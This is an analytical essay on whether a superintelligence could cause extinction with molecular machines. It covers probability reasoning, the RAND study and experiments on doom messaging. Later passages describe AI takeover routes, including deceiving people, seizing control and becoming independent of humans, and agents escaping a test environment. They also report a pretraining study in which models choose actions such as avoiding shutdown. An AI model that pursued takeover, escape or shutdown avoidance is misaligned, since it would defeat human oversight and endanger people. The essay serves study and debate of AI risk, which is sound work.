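In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that seemed to support the view that an AI could develop such technology quickly. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the finding to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20 promising candidates. One agent noticed a long row of regularly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzymes, like the repeats that first led biologists to CRISPR.

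Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought information about it might have reached the model through training, but considered it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

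Anthropic had already acknowledged part of this history. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company noted that previous studies had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize key features of the system around it.

If Claude had learned from Mestre's files, the 21 hours would not include the human research that came first. If experts had steered the search, the result would show more about what good biologists can do with AI than about what AI can do alone. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin favours something like the second reading, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle either question from public information. Even if Mestre is wrong on both counts, it would be unfair to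 compare the agents' 21 hours with the time he spent on a doctorate, because the two probably don't cover the same work. Anthropic's own comparison, that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, is more modest and more believable.

The discovery is an example of getting more from existing data, but it did not replace any experiments. Business Today reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. These scientists have found that the repeats give rise to a set of short RNAs, but they don't yet know what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the research. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". The agents found the pattern for this enzyme in less than a day, but the slower work of turning it into useful knowledge has only just begun.

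### Results that would change the estimate

Both sides could learn from counting the rounds of experiments between a first design and a working device. An AI might, for example, predict how often a new molecular tool will place its atoms correctly before anyone tries it on a surface. If such predictions were repeatedly right, despite the field having so little past data to copy from, sceptics should become less confident that tests are indispensable. They should change their minds much more if an AI designed a machine with many parts, unlike any natural protein, and got it working in two or three rounds.

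Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if very capable AIs, with good robotic laboratories and plenty of money, still needed about as many rounds of experiments as human teams. The evidence would be stronger if the AIs needed few rounds for proteins but many for everything else, because that would suggest they had relied on decades of protein data.

A success by a present-day AI would be stronger evidence than a failure, because a superintelligence should do at least as well. Proponents can always answer a failure by saying that a superintelligence would succeed where a weaker system did not. That answer is fair for a single failure, but it becomes less convincing if AIs keep getting better at mathematics and the number of laboratory rounds they need hardly falls.

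*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes making such forecasts less vague by choosing a specific technology, stating what AIs would be available and what equipment they could control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Its example is a self-replicating space probe, but the method would work equally well for diamondoid bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to put a number on their statement that testing needn't take "all that long", and their critics would have to say how many experiments they think an AI would need, however intelligent it was.

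For now, a forecast of days or weeks is hard to defend, because a superintelligence would have to develop machines unlike any that people have studied and get them right with almost no testing. A few years is easier to believe, if the machines can work at all and people let the AI run laboratories for that long.

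## What does the wider argument lose if the scenario fails?

If chemists showed that nothing like a diamondoid bacterium could work, Yudkowsky's general claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone might be almost unaffected, or it might lose much of its support. This depends on whether nanotechnology was a reason for the claim or only an illustration of it. Some elementary probability helps distinguish the two.

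### The cost of a detail

The conjunction rule says that two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The claim that an AI kills everyone with molecular machines can't be more probable than the claim that an AI kills everyone, because molecular machines are only some of the ways an AI might do it. This is true even if the more specific claim is easier to picture.

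People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Burdensome Details* (September 2007), Yudkowsky describes a 1981 experiment in which 68 per cent of subjects thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The second group gave higher figures, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways relations might break down.

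The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1983 paper made the mistake famous, thought people judge how typical a story sounds instead of how probable it is. Watts (2017) defends a rival explanation, in which people do reason by the rules of probability but random noise disturbs the result. Under either explanation, adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable. A detail that makes a story more convincing therefore still needs its own evidence, and without that evidence it weakens the argument.

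People may also hear "A and B" as "A, given B", which would explain part of the nanotechnology scenario's appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 5 per cent chance of getting self-replicating machines, and that if it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies. A listener who is already picturing the machines will respond to the 90 per cent, but the whole story has a probability of only 4.5 per cent.

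### Does Yudkowsky break his own rule?

In 2007, fifteen years before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warned against treating novels and films as evidence about AI. A novelist has to choose one course of events and can't write "I don't know", so readers don't see how many other things could have happened. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the hardest step, finding a reason to single out that future from an enormous number of others. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would never call a film a prophecy still reason from it as though its events had happened on some other planet.

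*AGI Ruin* mostly obeys the conjunction rule. *Burdensome details*, a short definition on the Alignment Forum that shares the essay's title, says that details one makes no claim about "can be summed over". For the nanotechnology scenario, this means adding up the ways an AI might succeed:

P(extinction by AI) = P(extinction with nanotechnology) + P(extinction by any other means).

Someone who mentions nanotechnology but makes a claim only about the total risk across all scenarios takes on no extra burden of proof. Yudkowsky takes on part of that burden, because his lower-bound argument requires the nanotechnology plan to be achievable. But he supports the plan with engineering calculations rather than novels, so he has at least some reason for singling it out.

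Yudkowsky's warning about stories causes him more difficulty. In 2007 he wrote that a vivid picture can change people's estimates without giving them any evidence, yet he and Soares hoped that the story of Sable would make the danger feel more real. He complained that *The Matrix* makes people imagine armies of robots, when he would rather they imagined a superintelligence winning quickly and easily with nanotechnology. That may be a better picture, but it is just as memorable.

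A detail can also teach the listener something, which is a fair defence of using one. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably worry more about diplomatic relations once somebody mentioned it. Likewise, someone who assumes that a program can't hurt anyone may learn from the nanotechnology scenario how one might. But they should worry more only to the extent that the scenario is feasible, which depends on the chemistry.

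Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky criticizes Silver's reasoning in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. Six stages at even odds have a joint probability of 1.6 per cent, so dividing almost any outcome into enough stages makes it look hopeless.

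A sceptic could easily split the plan in *AGI Ruin* into stages, such as the supplier, the human helper and the first proteins, then estimate a probability for each and multiply them. The multiplication is sound only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. An AI that had completed five difficult stages would probably be more capable than the sceptic first thought, and so more likely to complete the sixth. It might also find a way around a stage.

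### Five routes at 20 per cent

Defenders of the wider argument often say that nanotechnology is only one of many options. A commenter in *For FAI* counted a dozen powerful technologies and said that, with so many, an AI would very probably achieve at least one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has five independent routes to killing everyone, one of which is nanotechnology, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. Removing nanotechnology leaves four routes and lowers that chance to 59 per cent, which weakens the argument only slightly.

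We learn little from the number of routes unless we also know how likely each one is to work. If a dozen independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 93 per cent, but it falls to 11 per cent if each has only a 1 per cent chance.

Assuming that the routes are independent is a bigger problem. Suppose all five rely on the same assumption, for example that a new superintelligence could quickly turn thought into working technology, and that this assumption has a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, none of them works. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 39 per cent.

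Evidence against one route is now also evidence against the others. If nanotechnology fails, the probability of the shared assumption falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the other four routes works falls to 23 per cent.

| Routes shown to fail | Chance that another works, if the routes are independent | Chance that another works, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
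| None | 67% | 39% |
| One | 59% | 23% |
| Three | 36% | 6% |

Real routes probably fall somewhere between the two columns, and how much the wider argument loses depends largely on why the scenario fails. If nanotechnology failed because enzymes can't build diamond, we would learn very little about what else an AI could do. If it failed because even very capable AIs kept needing hundreds of rounds of experiments, every route that relied on a new invention would seem less plausible.

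Routes that rely on things people can already do, such as fraud and hacking, would be less affected by that second kind of failure, because they depend more on how well an AI can deceive people and how carelessly people defend their computers. A list that includes them protects the wider argument better than a longer list of exotic inventions, which could all fail together.

### The ship and its boilers

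Readers of the computational physicist's 2023 review argued about this in the comments. The physicist had investigated only diamondoid machines and said so, but one reader replied that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone just as well. Another reader told a story in which Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She may be right, but this reader thought people should notice that she has changed her reason and trust her prediction a little less.

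A defender of the wider argument said the story misrepresented the theory. In the defender's version, Alice predicted sabotage, and when people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, she offered the boilers as one possible answer. A third version put on board MacGyver, the television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is lying around. If MacGyver wants to sink the ship, learning that the boilers are safe hardly makes the passengers safer.

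The first side answered that if MacGyver's ten most plausible plans all proved impossible, the passengers should feel at least somewhat safer, so ruling out even one plan should make them feel slightly safer.

Probability theory supports the first side about the direction of the change. Before anyone inspects the boilers, the chance that the ship sinks is an average of two figures:

P(sinks) = P(sinks, if the plan can work) × P(the plan can work) + P(sinks, if it can't) × P(it can't).

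If proof that the plan works would make sinking more likely, proof that it can't work must make sinking less likely, because the current probability is an average of the probabilities in those two cases and so lies between them. The MacGyver side can still be right that the change is small. It was 8 percentage points in the example with five independent routes, and 15 with the shared assumption.

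How much Alice should lower her confidence depends mainly on whether she inferred her general claim from the boilers or only used them to illustrate it. If she concluded that the ship would sink because she went below deck and saw rust, Bob has removed her reason for believing it. But if she knew from other evidence that a skilled saboteur was aboard, he has ruled out only one of the ways the saboteur could sink the ship. How she chose the example also matters, because people usually answer "how?" with their strongest example, and if it fails, they should be less confident about the weaker ones they left out.

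Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology partly to support his argument and partly to illustrate it. He has other reasons to think that great intelligence brings great power, such as AlphaZero's success at Go. But he relied on the existing analysis of nanotechnology to establish his point, and he used much the same example for about a decade before *AGI Ruin*. If the nanomachines proved impossible, he should become noticeably less confident that an early superintelligence could win quickly, and somewhat less confident that it could win at all.

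Others would need to revise their views by different amounts. Christiano's account of gradual failure never relied on molecular machines, so he could leave it almost unchanged. A reader who began to fear AI only after hearing about diamondoid bacteria should revise their view much more, at least until they have looked at the other arguments.

Critics find it hard to tell whether anyone makes these corrections. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites people who worry about AI. When a critic refutes one version, proponents may reply that it was only an illustration. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which examples their confidence depends on, and roughly how much it would fall if each one failed.

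### Extinction and lesser disasters

What the argument loses also depends on what it was meant to prove. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people who estimate the probability of "doom" may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization, or humanity's loss of control over society. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) defines the probability of doom as the probability that AI destroys humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill "all or almost all" humans.

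Killing almost everyone is a much easier condition to meet than killing everyone. Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The nanotechnology scenario was meant to satisfy the strictest definition, because machines that spread through the air worldwide would reach isolated villages as easily as cities.

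### RAND's search for a counterexample

Vermeer's team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, used that strict definition in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether one would try.

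The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as existential risks. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if the AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.

The team was less sure about pathogens. In the article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolate themselves would be the main difficulty. The team is more cautious in the report, saying in passages that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) that it could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

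Ordinary global warming fell short of threatening extinction, but the team concluded that someone who deliberately overheated the planet could present "a true extinction threat". The team called this a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. In every case, extinction would require an actor who intended it and overcame severe obstacles.

The report also considers combinations of methods that each fall short but might succeed together, since survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The calculation with five routes ignores this because it counts a route as a success only if it would work alone. It may therefore underestimate the risk, although ignoring an assumption that the routes share has the opposite effect.

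RAND's hypothesis was that no AI extinction scenario exists. One good scenario would refute that, but failed scenarios can't prove it, and three familiar threats are a small sample of the tools an AI might have. The possible counterexample is therefore more informative than the negative result about nuclear weapons. It shows that even a sceptical team that didn't invoke molecular machines could not dismiss extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review of possible causes, similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

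RAND's study left out nanotechnology and covers technology that doesn't exist yet in less depth. Its analysis of pathogens does include generally capable robots, which an AI would need if it had no human helpers. RAND therefore treated an undeveloped technology mainly as an obstacle to the AI, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop whatever it needs. Limiting the study this way is sensible for advice to governments, but it left his claim untested.

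The Existential Risk Observatory made this objection a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, saying that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods. One commenter replied that RAND had chosen a narrow scope on purpose, and that the Observatory should have started by naming a strategy that would work. Yudkowsky answered the same demand with nanotechnology. Critics of RAND who leave out nanotechnology have to offer another strategy or admit that they are relying on possibilities that nobody can rule out.

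### A replicator that biologists take seriously

RAND's method could also miss a danger that is unfamiliar only because nobody has created it. In December 2024, a large group of scientists warned in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and which would consist of mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control such bacteria. They recommended against creating them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe.

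A commenter in *For FAI* recalled a physics professor's joke: "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." The commenter argued that bacteria have not torn the Earth apart, so machines no better than bacteria wouldn't either. The warning about mirror bacteria weakens this argument, because ordinary bacteria live among organisms that eat and fight them, and a new kind of replicator might not meet the same resistance.

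So the fact that nobody has built a replicator isn't enough reason to ignore it. But the warning about mirror bacteria gives little support to the diamondoid bacteria scenario in particular. Biologists can reason about mirror bacteria from ordinary bacteria, which they have studied in detail, while chemists have no similar working system from which to reason about diamondoid bacteria. Biologists can also act on the warning now by not making mirror bacteria.

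### An AI that still needs people

According to Scientific American, RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. Molecular machines would provide both the second and fourth of these. Without them, an AI would still rely on infrastructure that, according to the RAND report, would almost certainly shut down if enough people died.

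The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that an AI could avoid this problem by taking control first. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of a population of nine million. An AI that gained control of humanity this way could keep people working for as long as it needed them, then kill them by any means and over any period. In the comments, a defender of the essay said the AI could take billions of years.

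The percentage makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside enemies, but it would first have to defeat or deceive everyone who might oppose it. This argument replaces a disputed claim about chemistry with a disputed claim about politics. It also needs a reason why an AI with secure control would want everyone dead, since humanity could lose control without going extinct.

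Another reader of *AGI Ruin* claimed that a superintelligence could kill the vast majority of people with existing weapons, and that the few survivors would hide in the ruins until it dismantled the biosphere. Dismantling the biosphere requires an enormous industry that doesn't need people, so this scenario only postpones the problem of how the superintelligence becomes independent of them.

Without nanotechnology, extinction would probably happen in two stages. The AI would first gain enough power that people couldn't stop it, and would later build an economy that could run without them. Building that economy from ordinary robots and factories would probably take years, and much of it would be visible. People would have time to object, unless they already depended on the AI too heavily to switch it off.

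## What talking about such scenarios does to audiences, research and policy

Critics of doom scenarios predict that frightening stories will make people neglect present harms, while advocates predict that a vivid scenario will make the danger feel real. Researchers can test both predictions now, whether or not molecular machines would work, and have begun to do so for extinction stories in general. But none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of nanotechnology, for example by comparing Yudkowsky's scenario with the same story told with a different weapon.

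### Does fear of extinction displace other worries?

The largest test of the critics' prediction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but as little as possible in style.

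Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Most ratings of present harms did not fall, which suggests that the headlines did not distract people from those harms.

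| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

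The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four of those would seem to succeed by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The only fall narrowly missed that threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results, which the text describes more carefully as showing no consistent evidence of distraction. Still, samples of this size would probably have revealed a strong effect. Participants also thought present harms more likely than extinction, even after reading about extinction.

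People filling in the rating scales could say they were worried about every risk, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also doubts part of the argument that institutions are distracted. Critics say that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI companies, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. That explanation is plausible, though nobody has measured it either. To settle the matter, someone would have to trace how legislators and funders divided their time and money.

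Some people make the opposite trade-off and dismiss the risk of extinction because of present dangers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the danger of extinction by AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the public agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other priorities were more important, and they mentioned climate change particularly often.

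The statement also contains nothing about how an AI would kill anyone, yet most people agreed with it. Advocates evidently don't need to describe diamondoid bacteria to get that kind of agreement. But people can agree with a survey statement without doing anything about it, and advocates usually want them to act.

### Which messages persuade people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to measure willingness to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came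 last.

The researchers think this is partly because people have nothing in their lives to compare with an AI takeover. They point out that nobody has experienced swarms of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule. They also think people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. Their results fit the second explanation poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet did better than messages about existential risk.

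This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last of six and still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have scored about average. A better-written message might likewise have raised the extinction theme's score.

Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that people who already work on AI safety were moved by early warnings of mortal danger, and so find it hard to believe that others aren't. That is a good reason for advocates to distrust their own sense of what persuades people, including advocates who came to the subject through *AGI Ruin* and assume that the nanomachines will impress newcomers too.

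Results from a live audience were more encouraging for Yudkowsky and Soares. In March 2026, Soares spoke about their book at Harvard for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

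The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and many already thought extinction about as likely as not. There was no control group, about half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and the speaker helped write the paper. It is also unclear which part of the hour changed anyone's mind. Two experts are far too few to confirm leplen's fear that the argument puts off people with technical knowledge, but the pattern makes the argument worth testing separately on scientists.

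Two other tests suggest that famous names persuade people less than advocates hope. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked people for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates most, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. In the first round, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them, even when they called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers attributed this to the counterarguments printed underneath. If so, presenting the nanotechnology scenario to an audience that knows the chemical objections could leave them less worried than before.

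The other test comes from Engagious, a research firm that ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the July script fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. That script cited warnings from three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Listeners had heard the talk of catastrophe as conjecture in July, but many were horrified in August.

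The firm gives no sample size or scores and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence for Leplen and Ricón's approach of starting with what computers can already do. Science fiction didn't spoil the effect, although participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves, possibly because the new script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. This fits the advice for advocates to acknowledge how strange the idea sounds.

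Making a danger concrete doesn't guarantee that people will support a policy. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write a story with an AI about their own lives under some future policy. For 1,007 people the topic was cuts or changes to science funding, and for 894 it was satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading an expert's account, writing the story made the risks feel closer, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But views on policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. The participants were also writing about themselves, whereas the victims in the nanotechnology scenario are humanity in general.

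Claims that the nanobots persuade people or put them off have so far rested on anecdotes, but a direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could write one account of an AI takeover in three versions: one with molecular machines, one with hacking and robots, and one that doesn't say how the AI wins. They would measure readers' belief and willingness to act, preferably again some weeks later, and recruit chemists and biologists as a separate group. By a common rule of thumb, each version needs about 16/*d*² readers, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,600 readers per version, which is within the range of what Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

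### What happened to grey goo

Nanotechnologists have already tried to get rid of a story about self-replicating machines. Drexler's description of runaway replicators had been in print for 17 years when the British press began reporting on the idea. A scientist writing in Physics World recalls that remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. The campaign organization ETC Group also warned about self-replicating machines, and about nanoparticles that might slip past the immune system and be toxic.

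In June 2003 the British government commissioned a year-long study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) claims that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted respected scientists to declare the technology safe and so "park" the controversy. Scientists had their own reasons to be cautious. The Register (2004) notes that science had just come under heavy criticism in the row over genetically modified food, and that the study's report warned against presenting nanotechnology as the answer to every problem, in case this provoked a backlash.

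The academies held a workshop during the study. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some experts were more concerned about nanotubes and other nanoparticles, and wanted more research into their possible health effects. The final report, published in July 2004, said little about molecular manufacturing. Corporate Watch thought the minister's plan had backfired, because the report supported groups that had been asking about the dangers of ordinary nanomaterials.

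The grey goo headlines don't seem to have distracted Britain from the less dramatic hazard of nanoparticle toxicity. They were part of a public row that led to an official inquiry, which set grey goo aside and asked for work on nanoparticles. This doesn't prove that the headlines caused the inquiry, since campaigners were raising toxicity at the same time. But it is roughly what one would expect if a frightening story can draw attention that people later turn to a better-supported concern.

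Meanwhile, Drexler was trying to withdraw the grey goo scenario. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories could make things with molecular precision without self-replicating machines. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), conceded that runaway replicators were still possible in theory. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler argued that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering they required. He complained that hysteria had distracted from serious issues, such as how research should proceed and how countries might compete over the technology.

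His correction was awkward to publicize because both headlines repeated the phrase he wanted people to forget. It also did not rule out a hostile designer, such as Yudkowsky's AI.

Setting the story aside let nanotechnologists talk about existing materials and probably protected their reputations, but it also meant that molecular manufacturing got little attention as a subject separate from goo. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) tried to separate the two, calling the goo visions probably far from accurate while arguing that "radical nanotechnology" could still benefit society. In the United States, the National Academies recommended experiments in 2006, but nine years later GiveWell found no focused effort. The Ottawa experiments have since shown that some of the chemistry was achievable.

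It is uncertain how much of that delay was due to grey goo. ETC Group says that industry attacked the idea of self-replication because it feared a public backlash, but ETC was campaigning against the industry. Some scientists, including Jones, thought the obstacle was the science. Either fear of embarrassment or doubts about the science would have led people to fund something else.

The case is also an imperfect guide for AI. Nanotechnologists could drop the replicators and still have a large field with its own products and hazards, but writers on AI risk who drop the nanomachines still have to explain how an AI would stop needing people. The more transferable lesson is that a vivid story can persist after its author's views change. Drexler had changed his mind about the best design well before 2004, but the public still associated him with grey goo. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares move nanotechnology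 to a website, many people will probably go on treating diamondoid bacteria as the argument.

### Lists of official risks

Government and company documents suggest that the nanotechnology scenario has had little direct effect on official priorities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither list has a separate category for nanotechnology, and the 2023 statement on extinction names only pandemics and nuclear war for comparison.

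A scenario in which an AI invents molecular machines might still fall under some of these headings, because it would involve a loss of control and probably self-improvement. Officials can therefore guard against part of the scenario without believing in it, by watching for AIs that do research well or evade supervision. They would be less likely to notice an AI making unusual progress in surface chemistry.

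The missing heading is good evidence that the scenario hasn't determined what goes on the lists, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. Someone might first worry about AI because of Yudkowsky's nanobots, then take a government job and write rules about pathogens, and the lists wouldn't show the connection. Surveys of the public don't cover this kind of influence either. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the public ranks AI low among issues, and that elites and institutions largely determine policy on low-ranked issues. The most important audience could therefore be a few hundred officials and advisers, and none of these experiments tested them.

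Public campaigns for ordinary regulation may lose little by leaving the scenario out. In the focus groups, people supported measures such as government testing and compulsory incident reporting whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to audits, safety tests and liability rules that also reduce larger risks, though they admit that legislators might stop at age limits. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to superintelligence, which is harder to justify by pointing to jobs or children. They need people to believe in a much worse danger, though it doesn't have to involve nanotechnology.

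### Stories in the training data

Language models are also trained on text about AIs that kill everyone. If a model learns from such text how AIs behave, people who write about hostile AI might help to produce it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

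The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The list flagged about 9 per cent of the main training data. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which would serve an AI with bad aims, for example by helping it avoid shutdown.

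| What the model read | Bad choices, scenarios the invented documents covered | Bad choices, scenarios they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Discussion of AI made these models choose worse, since removing it lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. But adding stories about bad AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over to new scenarios, whereas the effect of adding stories about good AIs was large and did carry over. Choosing at random would give a score of 50 per cent, so the models that scored 45 and 51 had little preference either way. The low scores are much stronger evidence that what a model read changed its behaviour.

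Companies train their models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did the same, using standard conversations and examples of preferred answers. The model trained on text about good AIs stayed well ahead. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also chose better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

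The researchers say that choosing between two printed options is very different from acting in the world. They had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and their later training was much simpler than what large companies do.

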